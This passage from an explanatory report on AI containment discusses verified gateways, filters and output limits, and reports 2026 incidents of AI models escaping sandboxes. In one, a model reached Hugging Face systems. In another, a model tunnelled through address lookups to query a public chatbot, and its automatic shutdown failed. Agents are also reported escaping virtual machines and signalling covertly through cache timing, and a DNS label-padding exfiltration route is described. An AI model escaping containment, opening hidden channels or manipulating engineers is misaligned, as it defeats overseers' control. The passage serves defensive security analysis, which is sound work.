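None of the gateways described so far can check whether a permitted message is true. The program behind the temperature sensor can report 21 degrees when the room is at 90, and somebody who trusts the reading may do nothing about a fire. A model that writes whole sentences could do much more, such as persuade an engineer to copy a file to another machine or open a new connection. The theorem about the gateway would still hold, because a person, not the gateway, would have moved the data. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their guarantee.

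One option is to ask only for outputs that a machine can check. Under formal confinement, the user doesn't have to believe anything the AI writes about its program, because Lean checks whether the program meets the user's specification. This works for many questions in mathematics and programming, as long as the specification covers everything the user cares about. It doesn't work for questions such as whether a company should trust a supplier, because no checker can confirm the answer.

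Operators can also shorten the answers. A model limited to a one-bit answer can't make an argument, but it can still give the wrong answer. If the question is whether a safety system works, a false "yes" could be as harmful as a page of persuasive text. Short answers therefore help most when a wrong answer would do little harm or when someone can check the answer in another way.

Operators could instead add a filter that judges content. Such filters make mistakes, so a proof can only put an upper limit on how often a forbidden message gets through. If a filter misses each forbidden message with a probability of at most 1%, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is at most 20%, even if the mistakes are related. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes upper bounds of this kind for more complicated policies. The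 1% is difficult to establish, because a rate measured on ordinary messages would probably be too low for a model that deliberately looks for messages the filter misses.

### The price of isolation

Several times in 2026, OpenAI had to deal with the conflict between giving sandboxes access to other services and being sure that they were secure. In July, models it was testing broke out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some sandboxes needed to install software, so OpenAI had given them access to an internal package service. After the incident, it removed many connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then told AI agents to attack the remaining services, and according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, they found vulnerabilities in almost all of them.

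Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that another model got out of its sandbox on 20 September through the system that looks up website addresses. The model's task was to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool gave no useful results, it found that the sandbox forwarded address lookups to the outside and used them to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

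Removing every connection would be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI reported that its stricter rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

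However, some tasks that seem to need the internet can be done without it. OpenAI uses an "offline world" of stored web pages to train its models to browse. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation. But an agent needs live access to send email or buy things for customers. Isolation is therefore most practical during training and testing, which is also when developers know least about how a model will behave.

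### What laboratories do now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's current rules. Frontier training has no live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI also monitors its models, because it concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone".

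The cluster needs some outside connections for operating and monitoring the experiments, so it is not completely isolated. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as wanting a "strict security boundary" that holds even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach it. That requirement is close to the "for every *u*" in the gateway theorem, but the evidence OpenAI describes comes from tests. In these tests, its strongest models continually try to escape, and OpenAI uses the results in the safety cases by which it decides whether training can continue. In the tests before October, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing, according to an OpenAI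 statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). But they found ways out of virtual machines, and they sent each other messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

These tests examine the real system, including parts that a proof would probably leave out, but they show only what particular agents found with a particular amount of computing power. A theorem like Lau's, about programs sharing a processor, could rule out the cache channel for every program on hardware that met its assumptions.

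No AI company appears to have reported using a formally verified gateway to contain its models. Tether comes closest, but it is a research prototype, and the parts that intercept commands and network traffic are not formally verified.

The remaining connections to a training cluster would be a good place to start, because several of them need only a narrow protocol. The cluster could send metrics as a fixed set of numbers at fixed times, like the temperature sensor's readings. For software packages, a gateway could accept only a number from 1 to 1,024, with each number standing for one approved package. Each request would then carry 10 bits, and a model couldn't attack the package service with malformed requests, because the gateway would write every request the service receives.

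Address lookups are similar. Since September, OpenAI has narrowed the protocol through configuration, allowing lookups only for approved domains and record types. A verified gateway could require the complete name to be on a list. With 16 names on the list, each lookup would carry 4 bits, not counting its timing. If the rule checked only the end of the name, a model could add a 63-character label in front of it and send more than 300 bits to whoever runs that domain's name server.
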